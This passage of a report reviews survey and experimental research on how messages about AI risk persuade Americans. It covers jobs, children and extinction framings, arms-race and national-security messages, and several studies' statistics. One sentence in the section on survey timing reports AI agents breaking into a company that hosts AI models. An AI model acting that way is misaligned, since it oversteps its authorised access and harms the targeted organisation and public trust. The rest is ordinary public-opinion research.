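If people clicked at random, each message would get about 885 "best" picks and 885 "worst" picks, and would score zero. Because each set has exactly one best and one worst pick, the scores of all 18 messages must average zero, whatever people think about AI. A score of zero therefore means a message is average for this list.

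With this many answers, chance has little effect on the scores. If every pick were independent, the margin of error on a score near zero would be about ±0.023. The true margin is wider because each person answered 15 times and the researchers weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The gap between A and C would still be far too large to be due to chance.

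People asked to rate 18 worrying sentences out of ten may give most of them an eight or nine, which makes the sentences hard to rank. MaxDiff avoids this by making people reject some sentences in favor of others.

### The order of the themes

Trippenbach and colleagues averaged the scores by theme. Jobs came first, children also did very well, and weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

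The three messages about children did about equally well, so that theme's success didn't depend on a single message. In the mental health theme, by contrast, respondents disliked one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", so much that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero. With only three messages in a theme, each one accounts for a third of the average.

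The messages also differed in tactic. Some described a risk, while others appealed to consensus or told a story. Describing a risk worked best in messages about jobs and children, but the researchers found that theme mattered more than tactic.

They suspected that worries about global security had raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction. They also noted that the survey ran in the days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

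The results by group are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The summary, which the Centre for Future Generations repeats on its website, calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the body of the paper, existential risk ranks last or second-last for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers posted a revised version on 12 November 2025, three days after the original, and there appears to be no later version.

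### Which groups preferred which messages

People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages on jobs and children. Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and people without children still ranked that theme second. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and those about mental health did best among people aged 35 to 44.

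The message about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a "security-oriented worldview". These may be one finding, since older Americans were more likely than younger ones to vote for Trump. The oldest respondents also lived through the Cold War, which could make such weapons easier for them to imagine, whatever their politics.

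Rankings within small groups are less reliable. A theme's three messages appeared about 10,600 times in the full sample, so the margin of error on the theme's score was roughly ±0.013. In a group with a tenth of the respondents, the margin would be at least ±0.04, and neighbouring themes could easily swap places by chance. Existential risk ranked fourth among the youngest adults, which is therefore a reason to test that group again but only weak evidence that they differ from everyone else.

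The study's focus groups complicate the result for jobs. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. When they talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to AI chatbots. A jobs message may therefore rank first and still produce fewer letters to representatives than one about children.

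To advise on whom to approach, the researchers used an earlier Seismic survey in five countries. Respondents placed themselves on 15 scales, each running between two opposing statements. The researchers reduced the answers to a few underlying dimensions and used a statistical clustering model to sort people into 20 segments. They then picked five segments whose members were both concerned about AI and ready to take civic action. The paper describes two of these.

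One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", is mostly mid-level white-collar workers, who are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The other, the "World Guardians", is older, more affluent and more worried about society than about their own work. Of this group, 57% worried about AI making decisions in warfare, and 60% thought there was too little regulation.

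The MaxDiff ranking used a separate American sample from the earlier survey. SafeToSay, an anonymous online guide to communicating about AI risk, wrongly describes it as a ranking across five segments, which came from that earlier survey. Nobody has published a ranking of these messages by the World Guardians, who might well put jobs lower than other Americans do.

### Why extinction might come last

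Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations.

- People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, so a message about extinction may lead them to turn away.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is more than 4,000 times as large after a year, but most people guess far lower. Warnings about fast-improving AI can therefore sound exaggerated.
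- People remember information better when it relates to themselves, an effect psychologists call self-reference. Someone can picture losing a job, but extinction has no obvious place in daily life.

The researchers acknowledge that their use of terror management theory and the self-reference effect is "inferential". Both come from research on other subjects, and none of their experiments shows that either explains how people react to AI. The ranking can't show this either, because it records which message people chose, not why.

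Their own results also fit the self-reference explanation poorly. Messages about jobs did especially well among people over 65, most of whom have retired, and messages about children did well among people without any. These respondents were probably thinking of their families or of society. If so, messages about jobs and children may do better because people can picture the harm, whether or not it would happen to them. In experiments reported by the University of Zurich, people also took specific, present problems more seriously than abstract scenarios.

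Disbelief may matter less than advocates assume. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), which the researchers cite, found that American voters judged existential risks from AI more likely than AI experts did. This agrees with the explanations Rethink Priorities collected.

The researchers also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and barely moved during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide" after news of Adam Raine's death. The researchers call this evidence illustrative because search traffic is volatile and doesn't necessarily predict lasting activism.

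### Whether last place means failure

Coming last on a list is different from having no effect, and the ranking can't separate the two. Statisticians often model choices like these by giving each message a strength *u*. The probability that someone picks message *i* as the best of a set is then

exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ)

where the sum covers the four messages in the set. If every message became stronger by the same amount, the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor and the probability wouldn't change. A public that found all 18 messages gripping could therefore give exactly the same answers as one that found them all dull.

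Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of people who see no message would sign a petition on AI. In one case, 20% sign after a jobs message and 13% after an existential-risk message. In another, 12% sign after the jobs message and 7% after the existential-risk message. The jobs message does better in both cases, but the existential-risk message raises the share who sign by three points in the first and lowers it by three in the second. The study could not distinguish between these cases because it had no control group.

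It also didn't measure anyone's opinion before and after reading. A respondent who already worried about unemployment might pick a jobs message because it expressed that worry well, without becoming any more likely to act. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard talk described earlier, where the audience answered before and after. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, but the result suggests that such messages can change some people's views.

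The ranking also depends on how well people can predict their own behaviour. *Rapid Message Testing*, a page from Grow Progress, which sells randomized message tests, says that people can't predict what will persuade them. The company profits from that view, and the claim is too sweeping, but the focus groups give some reason to take it seriously for messages about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe the choice in different ways, as the message most likely to make people act, the most compelling one and the most persuasive one, though people can find a message compelling without contacting a representative.

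Averages are also a problem for a study about mobilization. For example, in 100 appearances each, people might pick an existential-risk message as best 22 times and worst 47 times, and an inequality message as best 15 times and worst 25 times. The inequality message would score higher, at −0.10 against −0.25, even though people picked the existential-risk message as best more often. A petition counts signatures without subtracting the people who found it off-putting, so a movement that needs a committed minority should look at the "best" picks separately.

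The scores also depend on which themes were tested, because a strong message on a missing theme would have taken "best" picks from the others. Besides China, the list left out political disruption and any message that treated an AI system escaping control as a security threat. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that the researchers cite, 77% worried that AI could stir up political chaos, compared with 71% who worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently.

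Three sentences are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. The researchers concede that they could test only a few of the possible messages, yet they conclude that the theme itself is ineffective. The same caution applies to the highest-ranked messages, since the top message out of 18 is probably ahead partly because of luck.

The date could matter too. The survey took place in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious added this hacking case to its August script. Voters who have heard about it may find loss of control less abstract than the survey's respondents did.

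The study is good evidence that a short message about jobs or children will appeal to more Americans than one about extinction. It is much weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that a popular movement focused on catastrophic risk would be difficult to build or even counterproductive.

### Other tests of the same question

Few later studies rank AI messages directly. In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested messages from prominent people with strong views on AI to see which ones American voters found most compelling. This is close to how people encounter arguments in real life. But these messages probably differ in tone, subject and remedy, so a win is weaker evidence that a message's theme is persuasive than a win among Seismic's matched sentences would be.

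*UK Compass* surveyed 2,774 British adults and included real-time testing of five policy messages. It also asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, including child safety, copyright and access to health data, and they chose safety on all six. These were choices between policies, and extinction was not one of the issues.

A newer poll supports the general order of Seismic's themes. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, and the polling firm GBAO. Voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. The survey covered social media and data centers as well as AI, so it doesn't show how voters would rank extinction.

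Social Change Lab's British trial comes closest to the test missing from the ranking. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the group registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results later, and measured willingness to act across different AI harms. SafeToSay summarizes the main finding as "salience ≠ mobilization", which presumably means that the harms people think about most aren't always the ones that move them to act. But that summary comes from the same guide that misdescribed Seismic's ranking, and the trial took place in a different country. If the summary is right, jobs may rank first without being the harm that most moves people to act.

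A study by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, helps explain how a theme can rank last and still worry people. In October 2025, 403 people rated 16 concerns about AI. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers, so people who worried a lot about one danger tended to worry about the others. MaxDiff scores leave out this general level of worry.

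### From everyday harms to rules on catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to go beyond jobs and children. They hope that anger over everyday harms will push AI up the political agenda and produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. In their example, suicides connected with chatbots could lead lawmakers to require testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful against more dangerous systems. They compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually merged into a single environmental agenda, but call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction.

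They also describe how the plan could fail. Lawmakers might settle for parental controls or age limits on chatbots, and the public might then lose interest. Companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

The connection looks stronger for children than for jobs. A parent who wants chatbots tested before teenagers use them already wants something close to a safety-testing law. Someone afraid of losing a job is more likely to want new work and health care for displaced workers, which Blue Rose Research offered its respondents. Neither measure would stop an AI system from escaping its developer.

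## Experiments with arms-race and national-security messages

Seismic's ranking left out China and, unlike a framing experiment, couldn't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. Researchers have run very few framing experiments on AI and security, so the closest precedent comes from research on climate change.

### Computing a treatment effect

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people read a national-security message and 64% of them then support a testing law. Of another 1,000 who read nothing, 60% support it. The treatment effect is four percentage points.

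Another random division of the same 2,000 people would have given a slightly different figure. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that the data can't rule out. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₀ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₀ people, the interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ ]

In this example the square root is 0.0217, so the margin is 4.3 points and the interval runs from −0.3 to about 8. The message may have had no effect, or it may have won over about eight people in every hundred. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant only if the interval excludes zero, so this one is not quite significant.

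A rise from 60% to 64% is four percentage points, but it can sound bigger when reported as a 7% increase, since 4 is about 7% of 60.

### The 2018 arms-race experiment

GovAI's experiment remains the closest published test of a China-competition message about AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it with 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results in January 2019. All participants first read a prompt about an arms race, in which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) wrote that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control.

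*Appendix B*, the questionnaire published with the results, gives the text that each group read next.

- The control group, 510 people, read nothing more.
- The nationalist article, which 505 people read, reported that some military and technology leaders wanted far more government spending on AI research to keep ahead of China. They also wanted the government to develop advanced AI with American companies, particularly for military use. The article quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who wrote that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" could get there first.
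- The war-risks article, which 493 people read, warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they couldn't fully understand or control. It gave the example of a rapid automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk supplied the quotation, calling national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
- The common-humanity article, which 492 people read, contained the same warning word for word but quoted Stephen Hawking instead. He said that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization", but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world if they managed it properly.

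Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other said that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Both statements named a cost, whereas many of the trade-off polls gave a cost for only one side or for neither.

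| Group | Agree: more military AI | Disagree: more military AI | Agree: cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist article | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War-risks article | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common-humanity article | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

With groups of this size, the margin of error on a difference between two shares near 50% is about six points. Agreement with either statement did not differ by that much between any group and the control group.

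The nationalist article didn't increase support for the policy it argued for. Its readers were 1.6 points less likely than the control group to want more military AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that the control group had also read about the arms race, and the statement it rated mentioned falling behind China. The idea of a race may still matter a good deal, since Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on other nations developing them first.

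The researchers singled out only one effect, that of the war-risks article. GovAI reports that the article decreased agreement with military investment by 27%, which readers could easily mistake for 27 percentage points. The share who agreed fell by 3.3 points, and the share who disagreed rose by about six.

The 27% is probably a proportional fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. Among people who gave an opinion, the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 among readers of the war-risks article, a drop of roughly 0.19, or 31% of the control group's score. A slightly different calculation could give 27%.

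Even this modest effect is open to doubt, because the experiment made six comparisons with the control group (three articles, each tested on two statements). If none of the articles had any effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison looked significant. Judging by the answer table, a gap as large as the war-risks article's would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. That passes the usual 5% threshold but not the stricter 0.8% threshold (5% divided by six) that a Bonferroni correction would set. Zhang and Dafoe used this correction for other sets of tests in the same survey (*Appendix C*).

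The other reason is that the Hawking article gave the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet its readers answered almost exactly as the control group did. If the warning changed people's minds, it should have changed the minds of Hawking's readers too. Perhaps Musk's phrase about a world war was more alarming, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled the warning's effect, or the difference was due to chance. Researchers can separate the effect of a speaker from that of a message by varying only the speaker, as *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) did with warnings of conflict with China.

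Zhang and Dafoe concluded that their messages did little to change people's preferences. They noted that many people didn't see military investment and cooperation with China as mutually exclusive. The correlation between ratings of the two policies was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the more people liked one policy, the less they liked the other, in exact proportion. The strongest correlation in the four groups was still weak, at −0.12 among readers of the war-risks article. The researchers suggested testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, that explain how military investment could make cooperation with China less likely.

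The experiment is now dated. It took place four years before ChatGPT, and Musk has since worked for a Republican president, so people would probably associate his name with different things today. Views of China have also changed. In another part of the survey, 10% of those asked about the United States called its AI research the best in the world, and 7% of those asked about China said the same of China's. In the 2026 Pew survey, three times as many Americans put China ahead as put the United States ahead, though Pew asked them to compare the two countries directly.

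Nobody appears to have published a replication, though one would be fairly easy to run because the full wording is available and the data and code are public (Zhang and Dafoe 2019, *Appendix A*).

### What people want when the AI is military

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to a security or China message about AI and then measured their support for regulation, spending or a treaty. Two experiments from those years come close, but one is a pilot.

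The larger study is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare.

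The proposals varied in their purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation), who would develop them (governments or technology firms), and where they would apply (nationally or internationally). Before each set of three pairs, people read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. For warfare, the benefits included a battlefield advantage.

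People chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It also understates how often safety won, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, and choosing between them revealed nothing about safety or innovation. If safety won a share *p* of the other 57%, then

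0.57 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.12

which gives *p* ≈ 0.61. When the two purposes competed, safety won about 61% of the time.

That is a clear majority, but smaller than the 74% to 80% common among people who chose a side in the American trade-off polls. The difference is partly due to India, where the preference for safety was much weaker than in the United States. People were also weighing two other features, and careless answers would have pulled the result towards 50%. But the wording was more neutral than in most polls, since the researchers described both purposes in parallel terms and reminded people of the benefits of AI before they chose. Some of the larger majorities in the polls therefore probably came from questions whose wording favored caution.

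People preferred safety about as strongly for warfare as for policing and the workplace. The warfare result matters most for national-security messages, because the argument for a race assumes that people will put speed first once an AI system has military uses. But the proposals offered innovation in general rather than a lead over a named enemy, so the result is only indirect evidence against the race argument.

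Support for international rules, on the other hand, was stronger for military AI than for the other two uses. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people see most clearly in war how one country's AI affects others. The result suggests that a security message could build support for a treaty, but it may not hold in the United States, because the researchers pooled all seven countries when they compared the three uses. The preference for international rules came from the five countries other than the United States and China. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

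*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) proposes three explanations, one of which is that opinion on military AI may mostly follow opinion on AI in general. The study uses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. If this explanation is right, people's existing views of chatbots and other civilian AI would shape how they interpret a military message. Lundgren and Tallberg's data fit this explanation, since people who considered AI risky preferred safety more strongly than others.

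### When the technology belongs to a rival

A message about China may also change people's views of Chinese products without changing their views of rules for American companies. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Zhang and Zu, describes an experiment that could help separate these effects. Respondents read about a technology that is spreading among consumers, either AI or electric vehicles in the full design. The description randomly varies how advanced the technology is, whether a domestic or foreign owner controls it, and whether the foreign country is a friend or a competitor. Respondents then say whether the government should restrict or encourage its use.

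In a pilot, 199 Americans rated how much the government should encourage different technologies, with higher scores meaning more encouragement. Domestic technology averaged 3.5 whether it was advanced or ordinary. Technology from a friendly country averaged 3.2 when it was ordinary and 2.9 when it was advanced, and a competitor's technology averaged 2.9 and 2.6. People wanted the government to encourage advanced foreign technology less than ordinary foreign technology, even though the description of the advanced version promised greater economic benefits.

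That pattern would support the researchers' theory that people trade economic gains against security, but the pilot was too small to establish it. With six combinations and 199 people, each average comes from about 33 answers, so a gap of 0.3 between two averages could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is a general penalty for foreign ownership, but it was statistically significant in only one of the two models on the poster. Zhang and Zu planned a full study with 2,200 people in each of the United States and China.

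Still, the experiment raises a practical problem for advocates. A voter persuaded that China threatens American security could reasonably want to ban Chinese chatbots but leave American laboratories alone, and so might not support testing American models.

People's stated views on Chinese technology may not predict whether they use it. RAND points out that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults reported using TikTok despite years of national-security warnings.

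### Climate change as a security threat

Before AI advocates considered national-security messages, some climate advocates hoped that calling climate change a national-security threat would reach people who had stopped listening to environmental arguments.

In December 2010, Myers, Nisbet and colleagues tested how news articles about climate change made 1,127 Americans feel (*A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, 2012). They used six audience segments from earlier research, ranging from people alarmed about climate change to people who dismissed it. Each person read one randomly chosen article about the risks of climate change and the benefits of acting on it. The article emphasized the environment, public health or national security.

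Across the segments, the health article was the most likely to produce hope and other feelings associated with support for action. The security article seems to have angered people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, a group advocates had hoped to win over.

The study is limited evidence against security messages. It measured feelings rather than support for a law, and everyone read an article about climate change, so it can't show whether the security article was worse than no article. Dividing 1,127 people among six segments and three articles leaves about 63 in each combination. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on a difference between two groups that small would be about 17 percentage points. The researchers described the backlash only as a possibility.

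A later study suggests that any gain from a new frame may be small. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total. They replaced the usual argument for cutting emissions, that it reduces the risks of climate change, with arguments about green jobs and innovation, stronger communities or better health. They concluded that simply changing the justification was unlikely to increase support, and that advocates might as well keep talking about climate risk. They didn't test a security argument, but they did test health, which had produced the most promising feelings in the 2012 study.

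### How far the climate results apply to AI

The angry reaction probably applies least to AI. People who dismissed climate change in 2010 had often taken a side in a long political conflict, and an article claiming that the military threat was real contradicted them. By contrast, AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, too, people on the left and right had similar preferences about regulation. There is therefore no large group whose political identity depends on denying that AI is dangerous, though one could form if party leaders keep taking opposite sides on slowing AI down.

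A security message might also put off different people. In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 71% of likely voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 59% supported federal national-security testing of the most capable models. Democrats and Republicans backed the safety version equally, at 72% each, but Republicans backed the security version more than Democrats did, 65% to 56%.

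Nobody randomly assigned the wording, and the proposals differ in more than their labels. "Mandatory" means companies will have no choice, and "federal" draws attention to who would do the testing. Democrats may have disliked the idea of the Trump administration judging AI models, which has little to do with security. But the comparison gives no sign that the word "security" increases support for a testing law, even among Republicans. If the pattern held in an experiment, a security message would mainly reduce support among Democrats, the reverse of what the climate study suggested.

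The weakness of simple reframing is more likely to apply to AI, since Zhang and Dafoe also found that short articles changed little. Messages about AI might still have larger effects because many people are still forming their views on it, whereas by 2016 Americans had heard about climate change for decades. Loosely held opinions are easier to change, though an opposing message can then change them back.

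Climate and AI messages differ most in the remedies they can lead people to support. A reader convinced by Myers and colleagues' security article would have had little reason to want higher emissions. The speeches and filings that Abiri collected show that security language about AI can serve either side, so a message can fully convince a listener and still lead them to support the other side. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist article did not increase support for military AI, which is mildly reassuring, but they didn't ask about rules for companies.

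## Experiments with existential-risk messages

Critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis, and what appear to be the largest experiments on extinction messages tested it. The objection mostly does not apply to security messages.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

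In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis in three experiments at the University of Zurich. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and nobody could take part twice.

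Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Each person in the first three groups read five headlines with the opening lines of the stories. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the messages would differ in subject but not in tone.

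Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked whether AI was likely to cause an outcome or capable of causing it. The researchers realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so Study 2 asked about likelihood and impact separately. Study 3 asked all three questions. The table shows how people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group, with adjusted P values in brackets.

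| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

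A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, so they also adjusted the P values upward to allow for the number of tests.

The headlines made existential risks seem slightly more plausible. The rise of 0.28 was about 7% of the range of a five-point scale. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range and was not significant after the adjustment.

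Concern about present harms mostly held steady or rose slightly. The exception is Study 2, where people who had read about existential risks expected immediate risks to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The unadjusted P value for that difference rounds to 0.00, and the adjusted value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Adjusting P values guards against false positives, but it also makes it easier to conclude that an effect is absent, which is this paper's main finding.

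Study 3 is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the adjustment. Its rise of 0.11 had an unadjusted P value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, and a drop as large as Study 2's falls well outside that interval. Study 3 also had more participants, and each of them rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of about 0.15 points, with an interval that includes zero. If reading about extinction distracts people at all, the effect is probably small.

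People in Study 3 thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and that existential risks were less likely, regardless of which headlines they had read. This agrees with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk came last.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked people whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI regulation. They did not report those results in the main text, which is about the distraction hypothesis.

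### Articles and single sentences

Another experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, did report results on regulation. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from a commercial panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 read nothing more, 829 read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and 877 read a 405-word article about its risks in the same areas of life. On education, for example, the first article promised personalized teaching and the second warned that students might never learn to write.

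On seven-point scales, the risk article had these effects compared with the control group:

- It made people expect worse effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, by 0.80 points.
- It lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67.
- It raised support for federal regulation by 0.21.
- It raised agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, by 0.31.
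- It lowered trust in science by 0.22.

The benefits article raised expectations by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24, but it did not reduce support for regulation. This suggests that companies may not weaken support for regulation by advertising what AI can do.

The risk article changed people's expectations almost four times as much as it changed their support for regulation. Support may have moved less because it was already high, as it is in most polls, which leaves few people to persuade. It may also be that people can become more pessimistic about a technology without concluding that the federal government would handle it well.

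The size of the effects is less certain than the P values suggest. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. If they assigned people evenly, the article groups lost at least a third of their members this way. The more careful readers who remained may differ from the control group in education or interest in AI. The result describes people who read an article properly, and many readers of a real article would not. The paper also gives identical figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for development and for the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which could be a copying error.

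This study's risk article was also closer to a consumer-protection message than an extinction message, because it covered everyday topics such as schools, work and surveillance. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested a message that did mention extinction, but it was only one sentence long. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 adults from a probability-based panel. Some read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", which the researchers called the "Pandora's box" frame. Others read a "social progress" sentence about AI making people safer and solving problems, some read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

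The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, averaging answers about developing, funding and banning it. The control group averaged 2.50, the Pandora's box group 2.41, the social progress group 2.59 and the group that read both messages 2.55. The Pandora's box and social progress groups differed significantly, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning about the end of humanity lowered support.

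People also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: Siri and an Amazon speaker, two friendly robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effects of the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the speaker with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box sentence.

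That gap is large partly because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each. Even if no combination had any effect, the two extremes would differ by about 0.3 points by chance. The experiment is more useful as a warning to campaigners that a stock picture of a killer robot may change how people take the text beside it.

A 400-word article had larger effects in 2024 than a single sentence had in 2020. Length may explain the difference, but ChatGPT also came out between the two experiments, and the article made several arguments while the sentence made none.

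### Fear, hope and a federal regulator

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, comes closer to testing what matters to advocates, whether a message about catastrophe makes people want rules. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

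The fear article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers also found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not significant. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. The hope and fear articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read up on the risks or start a conversation about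 them.

She attributes the hope article's results to its persuading readers that regulation could work. This is plausible and would matter to campaigners, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the articles' overall effects, because she randomly assigned the articles but not readers' beliefs about regulation. People who already trusted government may have been more likely both to think regulation effective and to support it, whichever article they read.

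Roniger wrote all the articles herself to keep them comparable, but she agreed with a commenter that they must have differed in more than their emotional tone. She also said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to treat the results with caution. The dissertation was her first study of this kind, but it is the only study in this section that compares full articles on AI catastrophe with a control group and reports support for specific policies.

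### Before-and-after surveys

Many advocates use a cheaper design, in which everyone sees the message and answers the same questions before and after. The change then has two parts:

change among people who saw the message = effect of the message + effect of everything else

When people answer the same survey before and after seeing a message, the average answer can change for reasons other than the message. People may answer differently the second time they see a question, they may want to please the researcher, and some drop out halfway. A control group that answers both surveys without seeing the message measures the change from these other causes, and subtracting that change leaves the effect of the message. Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of the change the message caused.

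A weakness of the Harvard survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is that both of its authors took part in the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, was the speaker. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, led the conversation on stage. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

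About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The rise in their median estimate of catastrophe from 50% to 70% overstates how much their views changed, because participants chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the participants, 61% gave the same answer both times, 29 people moved up and six moved down.

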